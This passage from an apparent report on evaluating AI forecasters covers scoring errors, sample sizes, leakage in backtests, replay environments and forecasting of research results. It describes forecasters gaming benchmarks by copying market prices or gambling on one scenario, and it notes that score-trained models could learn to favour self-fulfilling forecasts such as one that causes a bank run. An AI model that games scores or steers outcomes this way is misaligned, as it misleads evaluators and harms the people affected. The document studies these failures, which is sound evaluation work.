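An expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. Three were impossible to resolve properly, for example because a US government shutdown had stopped the publication of the data. The agents had made four mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were well posed and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. They add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each count, so four errors in 100 become 5/102, or 4.9%. With such a small sample, the agents' true error rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%.

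Only two of the four mistakes reversed the outcome. In the other two, the agents answered "yes" or "no" when they should have cancelled the question. The three Gemini 3 Pro agents on their own would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the sources.

Outside experts rated 149 of the questions and accepted about 75%. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That 8% is roughly twice the estimated share of badly posed questions. On Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 8% are cancelled.

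Stronger models got better scores on the new questions, which suggests that the questions measure skill. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have scored about 0.207.

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, but its forecasts weren't truly live. It came out near the end of 2025, so the team had to give it GPT-5's October research and a false date. The agents that resolved the questions also ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so if it misread a question the same way when forecasting and when resolving, its mistake would have counted as a success.

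### What wrong resolutions do to a score

Wrong resolutions do the most damage to the best forecasters. Take a forecaster who always gives 95% to what actually happens. With perfect resolution, the Brier score is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. If the benchmark reverses the outcome of 5% of questions, the expected score becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0475$$

which is 19 times as high, although the forecasts are the same. At the 2% rate of reversed outcomes in the expert's sample, it would be 0.0205.

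More generally, let $d$ be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, and let $e$ be the share of outcomes that the benchmark reverses at random. The expected score is then

$$(1-e)d^2 + e(1-d)^2 = d^2 + e(1-2d)$$

| Probability given to what really happened | Score with correct resolutions | Score with 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
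| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.61 |

A forecaster who is always right and always certain now scores slightly worse than one who gives the same answers with 95% confidence. Bad forecasts benefit a little, because some of them are marked right by mistake.

These errors also bring the scores of good and bad forecasters closer together. For a calibrated forecaster, the average distance $d$ is twice the true Brier score $B$, so the expected score becomes $(1-4e)B + e$. With 5% of outcomes reversed, this is $0.8B + 0.05$, and a true gap of 0.01 between two calibrated forecasters shrinks to 0.008.

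Errors may not be random, though. FutureSearch's agents had trouble proving that an obscure event had not happened, since an empty search result could also mean that nobody had reported it. If the agents tend to answer "no" when they find nothing, their errors will raise the scores of forecasters who lean toward "no".

### How many questions a comparison needs

Even when every question is resolved correctly, it takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart. The best approach is to give both the same questions and compare their scores question by question. This removes much of the effect of luck, because a surprising event worsens both scores.

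Suppose one forecaster is truly better by 0.01 Brier points, and the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15. The average difference over $n$ questions then has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 questions, this is 0.015, larger than the gap itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs a gap of about 2.8 standard errors:

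$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.15}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}800$$

A gap half as large would need four times as many questions. This roughly agrees with FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, which says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. If the benchmark also records 5% of outcomes backwards, the gap shrinks to 0.008 and the number of questions needed rises to about 2,800.

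The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but many depend on the same events. Bosse and colleagues' set had 121 questions about diplomacy over the Gaza war, and one ceasefire could have decided many of them. If questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the tester needs about $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many questions. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, that is 2.8 times as many, or about 5,000 questions instead of 1,800.

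Real comparisons with people have been much smaller. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the professionals and the bots on 99 questions. The bots' average score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might have been better. Halving the width of that interval would take about 400 questions. On ForecastBench, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on these, and that Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on its own set of questions. These results differ by 0.005, but the confidence interval for the superforecasters' result alone is 0.034 wide.

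### Copying the market

A forecaster can score well without any judgment by repeating what other people think. ForecastBench's main leaderboard allows systems to use market prices, and the prompts include the recorded prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with these prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Staying this close to the market prices put it first among models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

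Dominus calculates that a forecaster who copied the market price from the prompt would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests.

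Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market without that correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to omit the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reason is doubtful for Cassi, since the institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard. It is stronger for the superforecasters, because Karger and colleagues chose them as the human baseline in 2024, before they had any scores.

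One remedy is to hide human forecasts. Metaculus keeps the professionals' answers from the bots, although a bot that searches the web may still find a market on the same event or someone's published opinion. Another is to measure how much a forecaster improves on the market price, as the difficulty adjustment already does, so that a score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the market. Dominus suggests marking the copier's score on the leaderboard so that readers can see who beats it.

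AI judgments are most needed on questions that no crowd has already answered, where a model that does well elsewhere by copying market forecasts would have nothing to copy. For example, there is unlikely to be a busy market on whether a particular model-organism experiment will carry over to the next AI agent. Where a market does exist, someone who just wants a good forecast may not care that the model copied it.

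### Gambling on one scenario

Linked questions also give forecasters a reason to gamble. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025 who thinks each party has a 50% chance of winning the presidential election. This person could gamble by picking a winner and answering every question as if that party had already won, whereas an honest forecaster would spread the probabilities over both results.

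Suppose each question asks about a policy that has a 90% chance if candidate A wins and a 10% chance if candidate B wins. The honest forecast is 50%, while a gambler who bets on A says 90%. Their expected Brier scores are:

| Forecast on every question | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% (gambling on A) | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler does much worse on average, because a proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best average score. But honest forecasts don't necessarily have the best chance of coming first. The gambler has a 50% chance of beating every honest rival by a wide margin, which is attractive if only first place brings publicity or prize money. A company with two entries could back a different candidate with each and be sure that one would score very well.

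A record over many unrelated events makes it harder for a gambler to succeed by luck. A gambler who needs to be right about five independent coin-flip events has only a 1 in 32 chance. More questions about the same election wouldn't help, since the gambler's forecasts would all be right or wrong together. A consistency check wouldn't catch the gambler either, because forecasts that all assume a win for A can be coherent. ForecastBench's rounds every two weeks provide some protection against lucky gambles, but one long political or economic trend can affect many rounds. Testers could also group linked questions and check whether a forecaster's lead depends on one or two groups.

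### Right for bad reasons

A forecast may be correct for the wrong reason. A model might predict that a company will miss its sales target because of a strike, but the strike never happens and the company misses the target because of a recall. That model would get the same score as one that foresaw the recall, but its method is less likely to work next time.

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) try to measure this in *WorldReasoner* by scoring the answer, the evidence and the reasoning separately. Its 345 questions are about past events, so it isn't a live benchmark, but the same scoring could be used on live forecasts. An agent gives a probability, cites its sources, and in some versions draws a graph of the events it expects to lead to the outcome. After the question resolves, other agents build a second graph from what happened and pick out its five most important events. The reasoning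 score is the share of those five that appear in the forecaster's graph with roughly the right date.

Agents that could search for evidence from before the forecast date chose the correct answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for models without search. When these agents also had to draw a graph of events, their accuracy was 64.4%, and their graphs included only 9.8% of the key events. Agents with unrestricted access to today's web, where they could find reports of the outcome, reached 88.8% accuracy but still named only 10.5% of the key events, so a forecaster can get the answer right without a good account of why the outcome happened.

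Reasoning scores are somewhat informative. Agents that searched and drew graphs named more of the key events and cited more relevant sources when their forecasts were correct than when they were incorrect. But the low percentages partly reflect strict matching, and AI agents made the reference graphs with hindsight. Chi and colleagues had people check the events in the graphs, but say the strength of the causal links is only approximate. A sensible forecaster can also expect the right outcome for a good reason that turns out not to be the one that mattered. For someone who can't run such a test, a long record on varied questions gives some protection against bad reasoning, which should eventually lead to bad forecasts.

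### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring assumes that the forecast leaves the event alone. In the earlier example of a bank run, it doesn't. Suppose that a published forecast of 95% makes the bank's real chance of failing 95%, while a forecast of 10% keeps it at 10%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but their expected Brier scores differ:

$$0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475 \qquad\qquad 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09$$

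The forecast that destroys the bank gets the better score because it makes the outcome more predictable. A model trained on such scores could learn to prefer forecasts that make outcomes more certain, even if no one intended it to.

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a model gives a 90% chance of a dam failing and engineers repair it in time, the forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81, though it may have saved lives. A tester could instead ask for a conditional forecast, such as the chance of failure if nobody repairs the dam, but that question can't be resolved once engineers repair it.

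Testers can reduce both problems by keeping forecasts secret until the events resolve and by asking about events that the forecaster has little power to affect. These precautions work well for a benchmark, but they don't address the problems that arise once people rely on the model and its forecasts influence the events it predicts.

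## Replaying past events to avoid the wait

A live benchmark can take months to show whether a new model forecasts better than an old one. In a backtest, the tester picks a past date, asks about events that have happened since, such as elections, price movements or experimental results, and scores the answers immediately. Several models can answer the same questions years apart, provided that none of them has learned the outcomes.

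That condition is hard to guarantee, because news articles, web pages and perhaps the model's training data already contain the outcomes. A forecaster that has seen an outcome can look just like a skilled one, so a good score on questions that resolve after the experiment is stronger evidence of skill than the same score on a backtest.

### How the outcome reaches the forecaster

Paleka and colleagues' paper on pitfalls in evaluating forecasters describes three main routes for leakage, one of which is the choice of questions. If a time traveler from 2035 offers to grade your answer on whether people will discover alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was no. Backtests can give away answers in the same way. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A tester in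 2025 who uses only resolved questions can include this one only if she has already died, which makes the answer no.

One published dataset asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. This question can be scored before 2036 only if a civil war has already happened, so a forecaster who knows the date of the test can infer the answer without forecasting. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. If a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and gets a tenth of the test exactly right this way, its overall score improves to 0.18. To prevent this, the tester should include a question only if they could already have confirmed every possible answer. The Sudan question fails this rule because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036.

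Search can also reveal the outcome to an agent. Testers usually limit an agent's searches to pages from before the forecast date, but a page can change while its recorded date stays the same, or show new headlines beside an old article. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated January to September 2024, they found a page with a January date that mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

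Even pages that haven't changed can leak information, because the search results come from today's search engine. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about US politics, an association that became strong only after January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic. Deleting pages that reveal the outcome doesn't fix the ranking, and it can introduce a different bias. If an article originally pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, deleting the article also removes evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

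A model's knowledge cutoff isn't a reliable boundary either. Developers publish it to warn users that the model may lack later information, but some later data may still enter training. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When asked about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the model normally answered that it knew of none. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15. This doesn't prove leakage, because the model could have guessed the date from October newspaper reports about a possible November meeting. A model's release date is a safer boundary, but a model released a month ago leaves testers only a month of events, which is too short to test long-range forecasting.

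Questions can also give away their answers when testers write them from the news, which mostly reports things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think of asking this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small text classifier from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where people write the questions, it scored only 55% and 59%. Adding altered questions that resolve to "no", as in the earlier consistency benchmark, helps only partly because the questions remain oddly specific.

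The news also leaves things out. If a company closes early in 2025, few later articles mention it, so a question writer working from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

### Looking for leaked claims

One way to detect leakage is to check the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into single claims and looked up when each claim first became public. A claim is leaked if this happened after the forecast date. Some claims hardly affect the forecast, so the researchers gave each claim a weight $\phi_i$, called its Shapley value. This is the change in the prediction score when the model sees the claim, averaged over every order in which it could see them all. If $\ell_i$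 is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other, the leaked share of the reasoning is

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

For example, if three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is leaked, the leaked share is 60%.

The team tested three models on 1,942 older questions, which had resolved before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and 827 newer ones, which resolved after them. The table shows the average leaked share.

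| Questions and method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Older, search with a date filter | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Older, search plus removal of leaked claims | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Newer, no search | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Newer, search with a date filter | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Newer, search plus removal of leaked claims | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

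The models can't have memorized the outcomes of the newer questions. The low leaked shares on these questions without search therefore suggest that the method raises few false alarms, and the much higher shares with search must come from the pages the models found.

A supervising model checks the explanation for leaked claims, and if it finds any, the system searches again to replace them. A final step makes a forecast from the remaining claims. On the older questions, this process reduced the leaked share by 83% to 89% compared with search alone, and made the Brier score worse by only 0.003 to 0.015. Performance fell more where the model had relied on hindsight. One task was to rank stocks by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019, just before the pandemic. With search, 73% of the reasoning was leaked, and removing leaked claims cut performance from 0.724 to 0.613, on a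 scale where a random ranking averages 0.5. For US Supreme Court decisions, performance fell only from 0.835 to 0.818.

This method examines only what the model writes, so a model that remembers an outcome could still give legitimate reasons for it. The model that makes the final forecast also still has its memory. The supervisor and the metric check claims in much the same way, so a leak that this kind of check misses would get past both.

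### Estimating how much leakage improves a score

A common test for leakage compares a model's accuracy before and after its knowledge cutoff, and treats better results on the earlier events as a sign of memorization. This test might catch leakage that the model's written reasons don't show, but Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that it can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd's forecasts, although they couldn't have memorized any of the answers.

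The likely reason is that a model knows more about the world near its cutoff, which legitimately helps it forecast events soon afterward. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage. For example, a Brier score of 0.12 on old questions could reflect only forecasting skill, or leakage could have improved it from 0.20. Asking more questions would measure the score more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

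They also show why a faint memory can matter. Suppose leakage moves an honest forecast a fraction $w$ of the way toward the outcome. The remaining error is $1-w$ times as large, so if the honest squared error is $b$, the score improves by

$$b - (1-w)^2 b = b\,w(2-w)$$

If an honest forecaster gives 40% to an event that happens, the squared error is 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the error to 0.09, a reduction of three-quarters. The error falls most on questions that the model would otherwise have gotten badly wrong.

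To measure leakage, the tester needs outside information, such as an accurate knowledge cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. The tester can also use a second model that hasn't seen the outcomes and whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. If the suspect model's Brier score is 0.05 better on older questions than on newer ones, and the clean model's is 0.04 better, the estimated leakage is 0.01. The tester corrects for it by adding 0.01 to the suspect model's score on the older questions.

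Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by deliberately adding leakage. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens of text that was identical except that one copy's news-style documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's left them out. Each of 988 questions had between 0 and 64 such documents. On questions with none, the two copies scored almost the same. With one document, the copy that had seen the outcomes scored about 0.01 better. With 64, it scored 0.063 better on average and 0.128 better on the hardest fifth of questions.

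The cutoff method found the planted leakage but overestimated it, giving 0.052 when the true average gain was 0.024. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model leaned toward "no" and did worse on later questions, which enlarged the jump.

For real models, the results were mixed. When Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with other companies' models, none showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. But one of the four, GPT-5.5, showed a jump of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with live forecasts that older GPT models had made. That comparison included only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The negative results don't rule out leakage, because the first comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11. Leakage of 0.03 would probably go unnoticed, but it could easily change which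 model ranks first.

### Three ways to freeze the past

In autumn 2026, three teams released environments designed to keep leaked information from the agent. The environments differ mainly in how they determine what was public on the forecast date.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an environment with 1,568 resolved events from Polymarket and 18.8 million news articles. An agent forecasts each event on several dates and can read only articles dated up to that day. The team took these dates from the pages' own data where possible, and otherwise used the day a web crawler saved the page. If someone edits an article without updating its date, later news can get through. A language model therefore checked the 15 most relevant articles for each event, and the team dropped the event if the model found a leak. But agents can also find and open articles outside those 15.

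Search tools improved all 12 models on the 230 test events. Without tools, the models averaged 0.769 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors on every option, which is about what they would have scored by giving every option equal probability. This suggests that most of them hadn't memorized the outcomes. Every model did worse than Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.498, compared with 0.546 for the best model with tools. This was true even though the selection of events made the market look worse than it was. The team removed events on which the market had been nearly certain of the right answer, but had no rule for removing those on which it had been nearly certain of a wrong one.

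Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, present FABench, a benchmark of 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026. Its archive contains about 20 million news pages that a crawler saved before that date, so they can't include anything published later, whatever date they show. Agents can also search the live web, but a language model first reviews each page and withholds it if it contains later information or if its timing is unclear. The model doesn't see the question or the answer. In one set of runs, it withheld 16% of pages as containing later information. When the team repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, they found later information in only 14 that the first review had let through.

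Searching raised scores by an average of 3.4 points on the 100-point Brier Index. The archive alone provided almost four-fifths of this gain, so most of it can't have come from leaked pages. On 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the leading agents did about as well as the market, and the best three were slightly ahead, but 54 questions are far too few to tell good forecasters apart. Some of the markets were also small. Of the 33 questions that came directly from Polymarket, half had less than about $10,400 in total trading, so their prices may have been easier to match than those of busy markets.

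FABench's archive is better protected against leaked answers than its questions are. The AI agents that wrote the questions on sports, culture, geopolitics and weather, and some of those on health, could search the open web after the events had happened. Their choice of questions could therefore give away some answers, even if none of the pages the forecaster reads reveal them.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results before questions resolved, so they didn't have to reconstruct them later. Every two days from September 14, 2026, they sent queries about 150 open questions to four commercial search services. Once the questions resolved, models could forecast from exactly what the services had returned at the time, including the pages and their ranking.

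To see what they would have gotten by searching later, they repeated the queries for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. They kept each service's date filter on and had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the results.

| Search results | Questions whose outcome they revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, searched later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
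| Tavily, searched later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and cases where the answer was already effectively public. The other rows show how badly date filters can fail. On saved results from all the scored questions, the four models in the main test had final Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market.

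The researchers had to choose the recorded searches in advance, so ForecastGym doesn't test how well an agent does its own research. They also test each model only on questions that opened after its release, so a new model needs a new set of recordings, which means waiting again, though only for a couple of weeks.

### Do replayed rankings match live ones?

A developer who uses one of these environments to choose a model needs to know whether the model that scores best there would also score best on live questions. The three papers' main results don't answer this, because they compare models with market prices but not with a live ranking. ForecastGym gives some reason for doubt. Changing the search service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models. The models' ranking with Tavily's results also did not correlate with their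 ranking with Exa's, although four models are too few to show much.

An earlier project, *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), did compare replay scores with live ones. Its agents searched today's web, but a language model removed results that gave away the answer or came from after the forecast date. This filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Across 11 runs, replay scores on past FutureX questions had a correlation of 0.92 with live FutureX scores from one week in May 2026.

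Those 11 runs came from only five forecasting methods, and the team matched repeated runs of a method to the same live score. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to almost 1. Four of the five methods used the same model, GPT-5.4, so the result is better evidence about ways of organizing agents than about which model is best. A stronger check would have many different models answer the same questions both live and in replay.

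Wang and colleagues criticize the filter because it has access to the correct answer. In one case, it removed a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. If a filter removes correct predictions and leaves incorrect ones, the remaining evidence points away from the truth, and a good forecaster could look worse than it is.

### Training on past events

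Replay also makes it practical to train models on outcomes. Training takes many rounds, and in each one the model makes forecasts, receives scores, and changes slightly. FABench's questions had a median wait of 62 days, so 100 rounds in sequence would take about 17 years with live questions. With past events, forecasts can be scored immediately, which let Chandak and colleagues train their forecasting model.

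Ye and colleagues had a larger Qwen model research and forecast 1,028 past events, then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate it. On 230 test events, which all opened after the training events had closed, training improved the smaller model's score from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better). That is only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every outcome equal probability. The trained model also used its tools 3.7 times per forecast, up from 1.4, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to look things up.

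The order of training examples can create a new leak. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then trains on a question about who will win the primaries. The winner of the election must have won a primary, so the model can get the second question right without forecasting, and training would then reward it for remembering outcomes.

Sorting the questions by date prevents this but causes a different problem. By the time the model reaches a question about November, it has already learned what happened up to October. It practices forecasting a few weeks ahead, even if the question was meant to test a forecast from the previous January. In environments that revisit an event on several dates, the answer is the same each time, so a model rewarded for the correct forecast on one date could repeat it on the others. Paleka and colleagues would like a training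 method that penalizes memorizing particular events, but they don't propose one. Without one, a rising score during training could reflect better memory as easily as better forecasting, so developers need to test the model on events that began after the last training example.

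## Predicting research results before they are known

Most forecasting benchmarks cover elections, prices and other public events, but alignment researchers need judgments about research. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing these judgments with a kind of backtest, using research projects that finished after a model's knowledge cutoff. These projects involved many fuzzy decisions, such as which experiment to trust or which idea to drop, and their results show how some of those decisions turned out. A tester can give the model what the researchers knew at an earlier date and ask what they found next, taking the usual precautions against leakage.

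A tester could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a half-finished project and compare the next steps it proposes with those the human researchers took. Non-experts could try to solve an already solved problem with an agent's help, which would show how best to divide the work to reach the right answer. Older models have earlier training cutoffs, so testers can use more research finished since then, but these models are also weaker.

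### Ten papers that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues also want to test predictions about sets of correlated events, because a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain results. In their earlier example, ten papers could all mislead if they shared a false assumption, such as a wrong theory of how agents behave.

Scoring predictions one at a time can't show whether a forecaster understands that results can depend on each other. Suppose ten results each have a 90% chance of holding up, but all rest on one assumption, so they all hold or all fail. One forecaster knows this, while another treats the results as independent. Both give each result 90%, so they get identical scores when each prediction is scored separately. Their answers differ only when the tester asks about the results together, such as the chance that all ten hold.

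| Question | Forecast, knowing the link | Forecast, assuming independence | Expected Brier scores | Expected logarithmic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this one result hold up? | 90% | 90% | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Will all ten hold up? | 90% | 35% | 0.09 and 0.39 | 0.33 and 0.99 |
| Will all ten fail? | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.09 and 0.10 | 0.33 and 2.30 |

The last row has the most dangerous mistake, and the Brier score hardly penalizes it. The logarithmic score does, so it is better for questions about rare disasters. A test like this also needs many sets of results, because each set provides only one check of its shared assumption. Twenty sets of ten papers contain 200 results, but on average only two failed assumptions.

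Links between results can be hard to find. They may come from agents with the same training data, reviewers with the same biases, or studies with the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose two results each have an independent 50% chance of holding up, and a third holds up only if the first two both hold up or both fail. Any two of these results are independent, yet all three hold up 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

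### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two research ideas, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, would work better. They took the ideas in each pair and their results from the same conference paper, and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the knowledge cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

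GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52% of the time. After it was trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool to search earlier papers, it reached 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning first didn't help, probably because it learned from its own poor explanations.

The researchers describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but the scoring was strict. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, reversing the order the second time, and marked a model wrong if it changed its choice. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, so a score near 50% may reflect some skill. But a model that guessed once per pair and kept to its guess would also score 50%.

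On 45 pairs from language research, the trained system was right on 29 and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22. Counting only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic raised the human score to 27. The comparison shows that experts find the task hard, but a difference of a few pairs is weak evidence that the system is better.

The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on benchmark results matched or outperformed leading models. The researchers hadn't yet shown that this helps anyone shortlist ideas.

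### Forecasting scientific advances

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested a wider range of predictions. Their benchmark, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in fields from biology to AI. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on advances after its cutoff. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 was the best at recognizing which approach would work.

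| Task | GPT-5.4 | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of four approaches will succeed | 79% | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether an advance will happen by a given date | 49% | 57% by always saying no |
| Name the month in which it will appear | 0.27 | 0.86 by always giving the average date |
| Describe a way to solve the problem | 5.0 out of 10 | none |

The score for dates is $e^{-0.1d}$, where $d$ is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and an answer ten months off scores 0.37. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can often recognize a plausible approach but can't reliably tell whether or when it will succeed.

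Part of this gap probably comes from how the questions were written. The team made questions with the answer "no" by altering the claims in real papers. One paper reported how metals interact in certain catalysts, and the altered question added the condition that the particles were smaller than 2 nanometers. The answer counts as "no" because the paper's abstract doesn't support the altered claim, but nobody showed that the claim was false. Even when the papers were already online and web search was unrestricted, four models answered only 58% to 78% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

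The date questions have a different problem, which is that they include only advances that had happened by March 2026. If ten similar problems each seem likely to take about two years, the test will include only those solved quickly, so a sensible forecaster will look too pessimistic. The simple alternative in the table also uses the average date of the test events, which no forecaster could have known.

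Even with better questions, AI models might still predict results less accurately than people. On yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly after reading the same evidence. But many of the results were already public when people took part, and although they skipped any they recognized, some may have half-remembered an answer. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so the comparison doesn't show that people would beat current models.

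### Forecasting experiments before anyone runs them

Researchers can avoid relying on published papers by running the experiments themselves. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photos. They asked for half of the changes to improve the program's score and the other half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each program's new score from its code and the proposed change.

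Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the real changes, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% and an $R^2$ of 0.13. These results may overstate how well models would choose among real proposals, because telling a harmful change from a helpful one may be easier than telling which of several promising changes will work.

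Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For Opus 5.5, each extra unit of real change went with only 0.61 units of predicted change. But a good forecaster who is unsure *should* make less extreme predictions than the results that follow. Someone using the forecasts wants to know the reverse, which is how much real change to expect for each unit of predicted change. That slope is $R^2$ divided by the slope the team reported:

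$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

Each extra unit of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted corresponded to about 0.8 units of actual improvement, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme. The figure was also below 1 for the other four models.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also estimates how accurate such predictions could be. The models tested predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same project. Repeating the project's last score gave an average error of 0.608 on the paper's scale. Training the same system again gives slightly different results, so even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.21. The best models closed half the gap between these two figures.

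Giving a model records of past experiments can improve its predictions more than switching to a stronger model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine AI research settings, such as training a small language model or teaching a model to write code. Claude Opus 5 then ranked new experiments by how well it expected them to work. In five of these settings, the average correlation between its predicted rankings and the actual ones was 0.51 without the records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. The team also compared 13 models in one setting, and the weakest model with records had a higher correlation (0.64) than the strongest model without them (0.62).

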